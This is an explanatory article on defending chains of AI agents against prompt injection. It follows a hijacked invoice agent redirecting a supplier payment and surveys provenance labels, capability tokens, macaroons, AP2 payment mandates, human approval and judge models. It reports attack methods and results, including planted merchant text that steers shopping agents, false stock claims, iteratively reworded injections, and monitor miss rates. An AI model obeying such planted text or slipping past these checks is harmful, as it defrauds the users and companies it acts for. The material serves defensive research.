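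Signatures are still useful, though. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) proposes that a receiver label a message's content with its verified source, so that the source is still taken into account when an agent uses the message later.

Two companies may have no runtime that they both trust. Suppose an outside firm hosts the invoice agent. The firm's runtime could attach an accurate label to the request, but Dana's payment agent can rely on that label only as far as her company trusts the firm's software. Without that trust, the agent has to treat the whole request as untrusted, including the €400 that Dana really asked for.

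Even with one trustworthy runtime, labels accumulate as agents exchange messages. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this without language models. Their labels marked sensitive data, but labels for untrusted data would spread by the same rule. For jobs with 20 tool calls shared among five agents, they counted the calls that introduced a sensitive label or came after an agent had picked one up.

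Routing all messages through a central coordinator was among the worst arrangements, because the coordinator collected every agent's labels and passed them on. When 4 of the 20 calls introduced a label, the share of affected calls was about five percentage points higher with a coordinator than when agents messaged each other directly. Using more agents and giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them both reduced the spread. But direct links have to be monitored, and their number can grow with the square of the number of agents. No arrangement stopped labels from spreading, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems will need safe ways to relax them.

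### Labels in memory

Many agents save notes for later sessions. *From Agent Traces to Trust* points out that if a note contains untrusted text, one attack can keep influencing the agent long after the session where it began. By then, the document the text came from may be gone, and the note looks like the agent's own work.

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, sign each entry in an agent's memory and also record the earlier entries it came from. Every link between a parent entry *p* and a new entry *c* has a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for how strongly the parent influenced the new entry. Trust levels *t* run from 0 for trusted to 3 for outside material, and the new entry takes the worst level among its strong parents:

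*t*(*c*) = max { *t*(*p*) : *w*(*p*, *c*) > τ }

The company chooses the threshold τ. If each link is above τ, a summary of an untrusted document is also untrusted, and so is a summary of that summary. Before a sensitive action, a separate check reads the labels of the entries that led to it.

Setting the weights is the hard part. The simplest method gives a weight of 1 to everything the model had in its context, which keeps every label but marks far too much as untrusted. Another uses a second model to score each parent's influence. A third derives them from the model's internals, which requires access that many companies don't have.

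Scores can fall over a long chain. If the first link scores 0.9 and each later link scores 70% of the one before, the fifth scores about 0.22. A threshold of 0.3 would drop the label at the fifth link, while a threshold of 0.1 would keep it on all five.

If no parent scores above the threshold, MemLineage treats the new entry as trusted. An attacker who tricked the scoring model into giving low scores would therefore remove the untrusted label. Ouyang and Hou format the text to make this harder. A company can also reverse the default and treat such entries as untrusted, but this causes more false alarms. For a system that guards payments, reversing the default seems better.

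They compared MemLineage with signatures alone in a scripted test:

| Defence | Entry from an unregistered writer | Poisoned entry saved under the agent's own key | Agent's own note based on an untrusted source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| Signatures only | Blocked | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| MemLineage | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

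The script fixed the attacks and used the simplest weights, so the table shows how the mechanism performs when the scoring makes no errors. In a small live test, GPT-5.3-codex summarised an untrusted document in one session and used the summary in another. The model took the attacker's action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage.

MemLineage can also apply a separate rule to each detail of an action. A company might let the recipient of a payment come from a trusted bill or a new request from the user, but not from an outside to-do list. If the recipient comes from an untrusted source, MemLineage substitutes one from a trusted source, if available, and retries the action. On six combinations of a banking task and an attack from AgentDojo, this blocked every attack and completed the task in five, compared with four when MemLineage simply refused the action.

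In that test, the trusted recipients came from the benchmark's record of the correct bills. Ouyang and Hou suggest a real company could use invoices from its bank's systems or a verified list of contacts. Dana's company has neither for a new supplier, so MemLineage would refuse the payment.

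## Narrowing authority at every hop

Labels are meant to keep an attacker's text from influencing a payment. Another approach is to assume that an attacker will eventually hijack an agent, and to limit what the agent can do when that happens.

Under what security engineers call least privilege, each program gets only the authority it needs for its task. In a delegation chain, each agent should likewise pass on only the authority the next one needs. For example, Surapani and colleagues say an agent that only has to summarise something shouldn't inherit permission to write. They describe narrowing at each hop as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not yet a settled consensus.

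### The narrowing rule

Let *S*ᵢ be the scope at hop *i*, meaning the set of actions that the agent there may take. The rule is

*S*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *S*ᵢ

An agent may pass on some or all of its authority, but no more. If every agent follows this rule, the last one can do only what Dana permitted at the start, however long the chain is. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) proves this by induction. The proof assumes that a trusted program enforces the rule at every hop and checks each action against the scope before it happens. The prototype by Donno and colleagues failed to enforce the rule at every hop.

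A scope can include more than a list of actions. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) also requires that the next agent's budget and expiry time not exceed those of the agent that delegates to it. A program can determine that "read customer case 123" is narrower than "read all support records" only if someone has defined how to compare the two scopes.

Budgets are harder to narrow because spending adds up across agents. Suppose the coordinator may make one purchase and passes that permission to two agents. Each agent's scope lies within the coordinator's, but Wei and Xiong point out that together they will make two purchases. *The Agent Operating System* therefore limits the combined budgets of agents working at the same time to what the delegating agent has left. A program has to keep the shared total and update it in a single step, or two agents could both spend the last €500.

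### Macaroons

A macaroon is a token that lets an agent narrow its authority without asking a server for a new token. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced the design for cloud services. Like a web cookie, a macaroon works for anyone who holds it, but it also contains a list of restrictions, called caveats. A holder can add a caveat before passing the macaroon on, but can't remove one.

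This works because of HMAC, a keyed hash that produces message authentication codes like the one in Donno and colleagues' prototype. Nobody can produce the code without the secret key, or work out the key from the code. The service that issues a macaroon has a secret root key *K* and computes the first signature from an identifier:

sig₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

Each new caveat then changes the signature:

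sigᵢ₊₁ = HMAC(sigᵢ, caveatᵢ₊₁)

The macaroon contains the identifier, all the caveats in readable form, and only the latest signature. That signature is the key for adding the next caveat. To remove a caveat, a holder would need the signature that preceded it, which the macaroon no longer contains. When a request arrives with the macaroon, the service recomputes the chain from *K*, compares the result with the macaroon's signature, and checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

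Suppose the service that carries out transfers for Dana's company issues a macaroon for her job.

1. Dana's software adds "action = pay a supplier" and gives the macaroon to the coordinator. Its signature is sig₁.
2. The coordinator adds "amount ≤ €500", which produces sig₂, and gives the result to the invoice agent.
3. The invoice agent adds "expires at 15:05", which produces sig₃, and gives the result to the payment agent.

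The payment agent presents the macaroon to the transfer service along with the payment order. If the hijacked invoice agent asked for €4,000, the service refuses. The invoice agent can't remove the cap because it never had sig₁. It could add the caveat "amount ≤ €5,000", but the request would still have to satisfy the old cap.

A request to send €400 to the attacker satisfies all three caveats. To stop it, the coordinator has to name the supplier's account in another caveat before the invoice agent opens the document.

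| Caveats on the payment | €400 to the supplier | €4,000 to the attacker | €400 to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a supplier | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The same, up to €500 | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| The same, and only to the supplier's account | Allowed | Refused | Refused |

The coordinator would have to take the account number from the company's supplier register, which again doesn't help with a new supplier.

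A caveat limits only the agents downstream of whoever added it, so Dana's software should add the most important ones. A hijacked coordinator could pass on a macaroon without the €500 cap, because it has sig₁.

Macaroons can also require fresh proof from another service. Birgisson and colleagues describe a photo that only a logged-in member of a group may open. The viewer gets a second, short-lived macaroon from the login service and presents it with the first. Dana's company could have its supplier register issue the second macaroon, with the approved account number as a caveat.

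The main drawback, which the dishonest hospital agent exploited, is that anyone with the key to check a macaroon can also make one. In practice, only the service that issued a macaroon can check it. Public-key signatures avoid this but are slower. In the 2014 measurements, computing an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds and an RSA signature took 458. According to Birgisson and colleagues, López-Alt (2013) proved three versions of the design secure in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*.

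### What existing frameworks provide

Twelve years later, popular software for building agents still leaves narrowing to the developer. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) checked three frameworks and the MCP authorization specification against eight requirements, including narrowing at each hop, revocation, and access decisions made outside the model. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the July 2026 version of the specification.

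By default, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight requirements. They didn't block a hijacked agent's calls to tools outside its task. None of the three is presented as an authorization system, so this is a missing layer rather than a bug. MCP fully met the requirement for short-lived credentials and partly met several others. Dantuluri and Sundi rate MCP twice, and the ratings differ on revocation, key rotation and audit, but both show that it doesn't narrow authority between agents.

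They also built a broker, a program between agents and tools that issues a narrower token at each hop and ties it to the receiving agent's workload identity. In 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised agent could take 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when agents passed on an unrestricted token. The gap is this large mostly because the researchers chose both the number of actions and the size of each task in the simulation. More usefully, they point out that the damage no longer grows with the size of the company's systems. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not released the broker.

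### The Agent Identity Protocol

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes the Agent Identity Protocol, which uses invocation-bound capability tokens. These tokens narrow like macaroons but use public-key signatures, so anyone with the public keys can check them. For longer chains, the tokens build on Biscuit, an existing token format, and each delegating agent adds a signed block that names the next agent, its permissions and the reason for the delegation.

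In Prakash's example, an orchestrator may use any tool and spend up to $5. It lets a research agent search and browse, with a limit of $0.50. The research agent lets a temporary agent only search, with a limit of $0.10. When the work is done, the temporary agent can add a final block, which reports a cost of $0.03. Nobody has to confirm that report unless the company requires a second signature.

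The budget ceiling written in each token limits only individual payments, because the program that checks the token doesn't add up what the agent has spent. With a €500 ceiling, a hijacked invoice agent could order several €400 payments unless other software kept a running total.

Prakash tried six attacks 100 times each. The protocol rejected all 600 attempts, a setup with ordinary signed tokens rejected 400, and one with no signatures rejected none. The ordinary tokens missed two attacks: delegating more times than the token allowed, and delegating without giving a reason. Both the protocol and the ordinary tokens stopped the other four: using a tool outside the scope, presenting an expired token, signing with the wrong key, and altering a token. None of the six attacks used planted text to make an agent misuse a permission it had, a threat Prakash leaves outside the protocol's aims.

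In a live test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol added 2.35 ms to a task that took about 2.7 seconds. *InterSAGE* raises the practical objection that every service checking such a token has to run an engine for Biscuit's rule language. Prakash acknowledges that a maliciously complicated rule could overload the engine and recommends a simple set of fixed rules as the default.

### AGENTCAP

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) goes further and issues authority separately for each tool call. When the model proposes a call, a program outside the model compares it with the company's policy. If the call passes, the program issues a signed token for one action on one resource in one session. In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once.

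In AGENTCAP, an agent can delegate its token within the session. The new token keeps the same action and resource, its budget and lifetime can't grow, and it must allow fewer further delegations. Before a call goes through, AGENTCAP checks the chain from the last token to the first. For each token, it verifies the signature, compares the limits with those of the token before it in the chain, and confirms that nobody has revoked the token.

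The policy can also mark details as sensitive, such as the recipient. AGENTCAP then rejects a recipient that comes only from untrusted text, much as the labels in FIDES would. This would stop a €400 payment to Dana's attacker, but, as with FIDES, it would also stop a legitimate payment to a new supplier.

Suresh and Gao tested AGENTCAP on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 planted-text attacks on agents with tools. They compared it with the same agents without it:

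| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without → with | User tasks completed under attack, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 69.9% |

Each result comes from a single run, with GPT-5.4's reasoning switched off, and the attacks didn't adapt to the defence. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o were only meant to make the agent write something, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used a detail the policy hadn't marked as sensitive, or a source it hadn't labelled as untrusted.

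These benchmarks test one agent at a time, so they provide little evidence about delegation. Suresh and Gao tested delegation separately in small scripted scenarios, where AGENTCAP rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in another session.

### Bounded Agents

A low attack success rate can mean that the defence works, or only that the model ignored the planted text. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) removes this ambiguity by assuming that the attacker already controls the model. The test software waits for the agent's first legitimate tool call and then inserts the attacker's call, so the model cannot refuse it.

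Muruaga's system gives each session a scope with four parts: the resources an agent may use, the types of action it may take, the classes of data it may handle, and the combinations of actions it may not take. At each hop, trusted software keeps only the resources, actions and data classes that both the delegating agent's scope and the next agent's role allow. It merges the two lists of forbidden combinations, so no hop can remove a restriction. The next agent also inherits a record of how much of the budget the chain has already used.

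Muruaga ran 609 combinations of a user task and an attack from AgentDojo, using Claude Haiku 4.5. The InjecAgent test used no live model. The software either allowed or blocked the attacker's call, so every attack succeeded when there was no defence.

| Attack | Success without the defence | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out, AgentDojo | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Deleting things, AgentDojo | 38.6% | 4.0% |
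| Changing things, such as calendar entries, AgentDojo | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| Stealing data, InjecAgent | 100% | 0% |
| Direct harm, InjecAgent | 100% | 60.4% |

The last row is the most informative for Dana. In the remaining cases, the attacker needed only one action, and the agent had permission to take it. Muruaga's system checks an action's type and resource, but not details such as an account number.

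Another 99 tests used delegation chains of two to eight hops, and all gave the expected result. Muruaga also designed 23 attacks that assume the attacker knows exactly how the system works. The system behaved as predicted in all 23, though one prediction was that an attack split between two sessions would succeed.

### Revocation along a chain

When Dana's company discovers that the coordinator is compromised, it also needs to cancel the authority that the coordinator passed on. Ordinary OAuth token exchange doesn't do this.

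Narrowed tokens make cancellation easier, since each one depends on those before it. If the transfer service deletes the root key for Dana's job, every macaroon derived from that key stops working. *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) uses macaroons between AI agents, and its central identity server can cancel a whole job by cancelling the job's identifier. This takes effect at once because every service consults that server before acting. Both AGENTCAP and the broker by Dantuluri and Sundi can also cancel a single token in the middle of a chain, along with everything derived from it.

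The Agent Identity Protocol has no working revocation system yet and relies on tokens that expire in less than an hour, which still gives a hijacked agent plenty of time to act. *The Agent Operating System* suggests setting a maximum delay for a revocation to reach every agent, since some may be offline, and checking high-risk permissions with a server each time they are used.

A company may want to restrict an agent before it is sure enough to revoke its credentials. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) separates the authority an agent has received from the part it may currently use, so that a change upstream could restrict the agents downstream while their credentials remain valid. AGENTCAP does something similar for single agents with a trust score that starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after each refused request or suspicious result. By default, an agent loses permission to change anything after two such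 events, and all its authority after three.

But Dana's attacker needs only one payment. If the first fraudulent request is within the agent's limits, nothing lowers the score before the money is sent.

### Misuse within the limits

Narrowing guarantees that a hijacked agent stays within its scope, but not that it does what the user wanted. Wei and Xiong state that planted text can influence which of the permitted effects occur, but can't add to them. If Dana permits payments to two suppliers, the attacker's text may determine which one the agent pays.

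Their reply is to describe authority by its effects, so that an agent has permission to send a particular summary to Alice rather than to send email in general. A planted instruction to copy in Bob then fails. If the user permits only one value for each detail, planted text can affect only whether a permitted action happens, when, and how often. A hijacked agent could still pay the right supplier twice, which is why AGENTCAP's single-use tokens are useful.

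This requires an accurate description of what each tool call does, including what an outside service does with the data it receives. Wei and Xiong admit they can't guarantee that accuracy. A wrong description would break the protection without anyone noticing.

### Harmful combinations

Two permissions that are harmless separately can do damage together. An agent that may read confidential files and send email can leak the files. Muruaga proposes forbidding the combination for the whole session. For three of the AgentDojo settings, five or fewer forbidden pairs were enough, along with a few longer sequences to catch an agent that copies a file before sending it. AGENTCAP has similar rules and a program that searches the policy for dangerous combinations before anyone uses the policy.

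These rules protect only against combinations someone thought to forbid. When Muruaga removed one forbidden pair from the rules, the success rate of data theft on InjecAgent rose from 0% to 39.9%. The rules also reset with each session, so an agent could read a file in one session and send it in the next. Muruaga proposes keeping a longer history as future work.

Some tasks need the risky combination. Dana's agents, for example, have to read an outsider's document and then send money. Muruaga lets the user's declared purpose lift the ban on a pair before the session starts, but then the ban no longer protects that job.

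### Tasks whose needs nobody knows in advance

Giving an agent only the permissions it needs requires knowing what it needs, and Wei and Xiong point out that this depends on a plan the agent hasn't made yet. To produce a report, for example, an agent could work on the company's own computers or send the records to an outside analysis service. Permissions that exactly fit the second plan are still too broad, because the first plan would do the job without disclosing anything.

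Veski and colleagues consider it intractable to derive a perfectly minimal set of permissions from a free-text request, so their system, CAPMAS, produces a short list instead. Before any agent starts work, a small text-matching model compares the user's request with descriptions of every available permission and picks the most relevant few. With more than 3,100 permissions to choose from, it picked all the permissions the task needed about 91% of the time and none of them 2.1% of the time. A general language model given the same job picked none of the needed permissions 53% of the time. Compared with giving agents all of the user's permissions, CAPMAS removed 99.5% of the unnecessary ones.

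In the other cases, about 9%, the agents lack a permission they need. A permission on the list can also be too broad, because the matching determines which operations an agent may use but not which account it may pay. Veski and colleagues add a language model that compares the final action with the original request, but they call this a heuristic defence.

If an agent discovers partway through a job that it needs more permissions, *The Agent Operating System* requires it to get a new grant from an independent authority, because the agent upstream can't pass on permissions it doesn't have. For Dana's job, that authority would be Dana or someone else at her company, and a hijacked agent could mislead them with a false description of what it needs.

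### What tight limits cost

Tight limits also block legitimate work. With no attack under way, AGENTCAP lowered AgentDojo task completion by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. In Muruaga's tests under attack with Claude Sonnet 4.6, completion fell by 13.9 points when the system refused every action that needed human approval, and by 8.6 points with simulated approvals. In the banking setting, completion fell from 68.8% to 50.0% without approvals and to 58.8% with simulated ones.

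Muruaga presents this as the tradeoff for stopping all the attempts to send data out, even when the attacker controls the model. Suresh and Gao reply that AGENTCAP returns its reason for refusing a call, so the agent can look for a permitted way to finish the task.

How well limits work depends a lot on who writes them. Suresh and Gao also tested Progent, an earlier system, with limits that GPT-4o wrote during each task. When there was no attack, Progent completed 68.0% of tasks, compared with 78.4% for AGENTCAP, because its limits often ruled out values that GPT-4o hadn't foreseen. When Muruaga gave Progent handwritten limits and a newer model, it completed about as many tasks as Muruaga's own system.

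AGENTCAP's policy writers read the benchmark's task descriptions first. A company doesn't know what its staff will ask for next month, so it would probably have to accept more refusals or write looser limits.

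## Checking the final action against what the user approved

Narrowing works only if trusted software enforces the limits at every hop. Dana's company could rely less on that software by sending a mandate to the service that makes the transfer. A mandate is a statement of what Dana approved, signed by her or on her behalf. The service compares the payment with the mandate. The agents in between only deliver the mandate, so the service doesn't have to trust their account of what she wanted.

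### The end-to-end argument

Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) made the classic case for this kind of check in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*. They argued that some guarantees can be complete only at the two ends of a system, because only the ends have the information needed to tell whether the result is correct. Their main example is copying a file to another computer. The network can check every packet, but a faulty disk or a bug in the copying program can still damage the file. The receiving computer therefore has to read back the finished file, compute a checksum and compare it with the original's.

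"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a case at MIT in which programmers didn't check that files had arrived intact. They assumed the network was reliable because it checked each packet on every hop. But one of the gateways between networks sometimes swapped two bytes while copying data in its own memory, where no packet check applied. The swaps corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and the files' owners had to compare them by hand with old printouts.

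Signatures between agents leave the same gap. They protect Dana's request as it passes from one agent to the next, but the attacker's text changes the request inside the invoice agent.

Dana's request is harder to check than a copied file, which can be compared with its exact original. Before the service can check a payment against the request, someone has to turn Dana's sentence into exact terms that the payment can either meet or break.

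### What a user signs in AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, defines such terms for purchases. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker. Ordinary code must make all the checks, even in a service that also uses a model.

AP2 has two kinds of mandate. The merchant receives a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the user is buying. The payment side receives a Payment Mandate, which covers the amount, the payee and the card or account. If the user is present, a purchase works like this:

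1. The shopping agent puts together a cart, and the merchant signs a description of the items and prices.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and sends them to a trusted surface, a screen that no language model controls.
3. The trusted surface shows the user the details, asks for a fingerprint or similar proof, and signs the mandates. Both contain a hash of the merchant's signed description.
4. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, verifies the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token.
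5. The merchant checks that the Checkout Mandate matches the cart it signed, and its payment processor checks that the token is for that cart.

An agent that changed the price after step 3 would cause a mismatch. The signature may come from the user's own key or from the company that provides the agent. If the company signs, everyone else has to trust that it asked the user.

### Approving a purchase in advance

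A user can also ask an agent to buy concert tickets as soon as they go on sale. Nobody knows the final cart yet, so the user approves "open" mandates, which set limits on the cart and contain the agent's public key. When the agent finds tickets, it writes "closed" mandates for the actual purchase and signs them with its private key.

The merchant and the credential provider then check both sets of mandates. They confirm that the user's side signed the open ones, that the agent named in those signed the closed ones, and that the purchase satisfies every limit. If a verifier doesn't recognise a limit, it must treat that limit as unmet. A merchant that can't tell whether a cart meets the conditions can bring the user back to approve it directly.

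| Limit | What it fixes |
|---|---|
| Allowed merchants and payees | Who may sell the goods and receive the money |
| Line items | Which products the agent may buy, and how many |
| Amount range | The lowest and highest price of one purchase |
| Recurrence and budget | How often the agent may buy, and the total it may spend |
| Execution date | When the payment may happen |

All of these limits are optional. An open mandate that names no payee lets the agent pay anyone who meets its other terms.

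AP2 also barely covers chains of agents. Under its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, one shopping agent could in principle delegate a mandate to another, but how it would do so isn't defined. Dana's company would have to choose one agent to hold the signing key. If it chose the coordinator, the coordinator would still get the payment details from the invoice agent.

### From Google to the payments industry

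Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added support for purchases made while the user is absent. At the same time, Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops sign-in standards. AP2 isn't a FIDO standard yet. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes AP2 and Verifiable Intent, a related framework from Mastercard, as contributions that a working group will evaluate and develop further. The FIDO Alliance says members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group.

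The card industry is also working on the problem. EMVCo, which manages the specifications for chip cards, has asked for comments on a draft framework for card payments by agents. As PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) explains, merchants and card issuers don't routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorized an agent to do, and the framework would give them access to that information.

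### Attacks that leave the signatures intact

Researchers have tested AP2 mostly on sample software. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) attacked an early version with planted text and concluded that mandates protect what an agent executes but not how it decides. The evidence was thin because it came from only ten trials of one task, buying basketball shoes.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) reports a much larger test on the unmodified sample software for version 0.2. A malicious merchant put text in its product descriptions, and the agents ran on the small Gemini models that the samples use by default.

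| What the merchant's text did | Success rate | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Told the agent to look up another user's payment methods | 90% | 50 |
| Told the agent to change the cart, for example by raising a price | 56% | 50 |
| Claimed that the cheaper product was no longer available | 73.3% | 90 |

The researchers had reworded the first two attacks over several rounds. The first had started at 32% and the second at 14%.

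The text in the third attack made a false claim about stock but contained no instruction, and the agent chose the more expensive product because of the claim. The cart matched the merchant's listing exactly, so a signature check could not detect the attack. The attack worked on all 17 Google models tested, at rates from 23.3% to 73.3%, and 41.1% of the time on GPT-5.5. It worked only 1.2% of the time on Claude Opus 5, which often avoided it by offering to check the claim with the merchant first.

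Louck and colleagues criticise the sample agent for leaving the mandates' limits empty. The omission is easier to justify in this mode, because the user is supposed to approve the finished cart. No people took part in the tests, so the results don't show how many of the altered carts a buyer would have noticed. No mandate could have stopped the first attack, because the agent looks up payment methods before there is a cart to approve.

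The researchers also checked what two of AP2's limits would have caught, by applying them to successful attacks from a related test on 27 models:

| Manipulation | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payment redirected to the attacker | 634 | A list of allowed payees rejected all of them |
| Price raised above the one displayed | 534 | A ceiling at the displayed price rejected all of them |
| Extra item added at the same total | 597 | A price ceiling accepted all of them |
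| Dearer product chosen | 567 | A tight ceiling rejected all of them, but a generous one didn't |

A mandate that also listed the permitted products should have caught the extra items, because AP2's rule for line items rejects anything not on the list. The redirected payments most resemble Dana's case, and the list of payees blocked all of them.

### Three other records of intent

AP2 is specific to purchases, but other proposals cover delegated work in general. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the login protocol built on OAuth. One token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third records that the user delegated particular permissions to that agent. The paper also proposes translating plain-language instructions into access rules that an auditor can read and a program can enforce, although the program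 will enforce the wrong rule if the translation is wrong.

The Human Delegation Provenance protocol, described in *HDP* (2026), records the authorizing person, the authorized intent and any constraints in one signed token. Each agent that handles the task adds a signed hop. Anyone with the public key and the session's identifier can verify the token offline. This check detects changes to the record, but it can't establish that a €400 transfer to a given account matches the recorded intent.

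*Intent Provenance Protocol (IPP)* (Haberkamp, 2026) more explicitly separates the user's words from enforceable rules. The July draft is an individual submission without the backing of an IETF group and expires on 3 January 2027. The protocol's token contains the user's instruction in plain language, but only for people to read. Software enforces separate fields for the type of work, the accounts or systems involved, numerical limits and forbidden actions. A list of permitted payees is optional. When an agent delegates, the new token must stay within the old one's limits.

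In the draft's main example, a finance chief tells an assistant to move idle balances of more than $10 million into short-term treasuries. The agents make 11 transfers totalling $340 million. The design can't establish whether these transfers match what the finance chief meant or only the wording of the instruction, though Haberkamp promises a cryptographically precise answer, because the protocol doesn't enforce the instruction and leaves its interpretation to other software. The draft's sample token limits a single transaction to $50 million and sets no total, so 11 transfers averaging $31 million could all pass.

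| Proposal | What the signed record fixes | What someone still has to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | A finished purchase, or limits on a later one | Which purchase within the limits the user wanted |
| South and colleagues | The user, the agent and its permissions | Whether the permissions match the user's words |
| HDP | The authorizing person, the intent, the constraints and each hop | Whether an action fits the intent |
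| IPP | The instruction and its machine-readable limits | The instruction itself |

### Dana signs an exact mandate

AP2 started with card payments and has bank transfers on its roadmap. Suppose the service that makes transfers for Dana's company adopts similar mandates. Dana looks up the supplier in the company's register and signs a mandate for one payment of €400, for invoice 118, to the account listed there.

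The attacker's text then hijacks the invoice agent as before. The transfer service rejects a request for €4,000 because the amount is wrong, and a request to send €400 to the attacker's account because the payee is wrong. It would also reject a second payment to the supplier. These checks don't require the service to detect the hijacking or track how many agents were involved.

None of this helps if Dana copied the account number from the poisoned document. Adding a hash of the document to the mandate wouldn't help either, because the hash would match the poisoned version.

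### Dana signs "pay whatever is due"

Now suppose Dana is about to go on holiday and approves a broader instruction, to pay whatever is due on the supplier's next invoice. She doesn't know the amount, and she leaves the agent to manage the account.

| Detail | Exact mandate | "Pay whatever is due" |
|---|---|---|
| Payee's account | Dana, from the register | The invoice agent |
| Amount | Dana | The invoice agent |
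| Invoice | Dana | The invoice agent |

The hijacked agent fills in €4,000 and the attacker's account, then signs the closed mandate with the key that Dana approved. The transfer service finds that both signatures are valid and no limit is broken, so it pays. A spending cap would reduce the loss, but the money would still go to the attacker.

Dana could improve on this by naming the supplier in the mandate, which doesn't require knowing the account number. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer to check whether the name on a transfer matches the account holder's. If the name comes from Dana's mandate, the bank will give a warning when the account is in the attacker's name. But if the invoice agent supplies both the name and the account number, it can give the attacker's name, and the check will find a match.

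### Asking a person

The company could instead have Dana confirm each payment once the agent has found the details. This turns the broad mandate into an exact one, provided she can judge what she sees. She would probably notice €4,000, but she would have no reason to notice a wrong account number unless the screen compared it with the supplier's earlier payments or another trusted record.

People also get used to approving requests when they see them often. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but any harmful request arrives among many that deserve approval. People do heed some warnings, though, and the type and design of the warning matter. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) recorded more than 25 million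 security warnings in web browsers. People continued past 70% of Chrome's warnings about a site's certificate, but past only about a quarter of its malware and phishing warnings.

A company can therefore try to ask users for approval less often. Louck and colleagues propose asking only when an agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest suitable one and the user has set no budget. This rule flagged all 68 carts in which a false claim had changed the agent's choice. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a more expensive product where the user had set no budget, but none of the 8 where the user had set one. The rule wouldn't flag a €400 transfer to Dana's attacker, because the fraudulent payment is no larger than the real one.

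The person approving a payment also depends on an accurate description of it. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, catalogued 48 threats to AP2 and built their own test system, because they found no complete public deployment to examine. In one of their demonstrations, a user wants a camera for at most $50:

1. The merchant's terms claim that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of authorization, and that the payee will be settled at checkout.
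2. The shopping agent drafts an open mandate with an $80 ceiling and no limit on payees.
3. A second agent, which compares mandates with the user's request, accepts the merchant's explanation. An earlier software update had loosened its instructions.
4. The trusted surface shows a camera expected to cost $50 and describes the $80 ceiling and the open payee as room for checkout. The user approves.
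5. The merchant charges $80 for the same camera.

The screen showed everything, but it repeated the merchant's excuse for the higher limit. Aviv and colleagues want it to show the exact limit, state plainly when no payee is fixed, and reject any limit above the one the user set. They also warn of screens whose summary differs from the data being signed. This could happen with a sample request in AP2's documentation, which holds the confirmation screen's text separately from the mandates. The agent writes both, so the trusted surface has to make sure they match.

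### Asking another model

A second model can compare each action with the user's request without getting tired, but it also makes mistakes. Anthropic tested a model that decides whether Claude Code may take an action without asking the user. The model wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized.

Those rates are less reassuring when bad actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 is bad, the judge will on average raise about four false alarms for each bad action and still miss roughly one bad action in six. Someone has to review the alarms, which brings back part of the fatigue problem.

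Vague requests are harder to judge. Louck and colleagues tried a check that takes less computation, measuring how closely a cart's wording matches the request. When the user named only a type of product, every candidate scored low, and a threshold strict enough to catch attacks would have rejected many honest purchases. In a separate test of Google's consumer assistant, the premium model identified a merchant's claim as an attack in one trial but followed the same claim in 11 of the 12 others. A judge model that was equally inconsistent would be a poor safeguard against an attacker who can try repeatedly.

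The company must also decide what the judge may read. Anthropic keeps documents and other tool results away from its judge so that planted text can't reach it. In Dana's case, such a judge could catch the €4,000 but not the wrong account number. If the instruction were "pay whatever is due", it couldn't check the amount either. If the judge reads the invoice to find out what is due, it also reads the attacker's text and finds the same account number that the invoice agent found.
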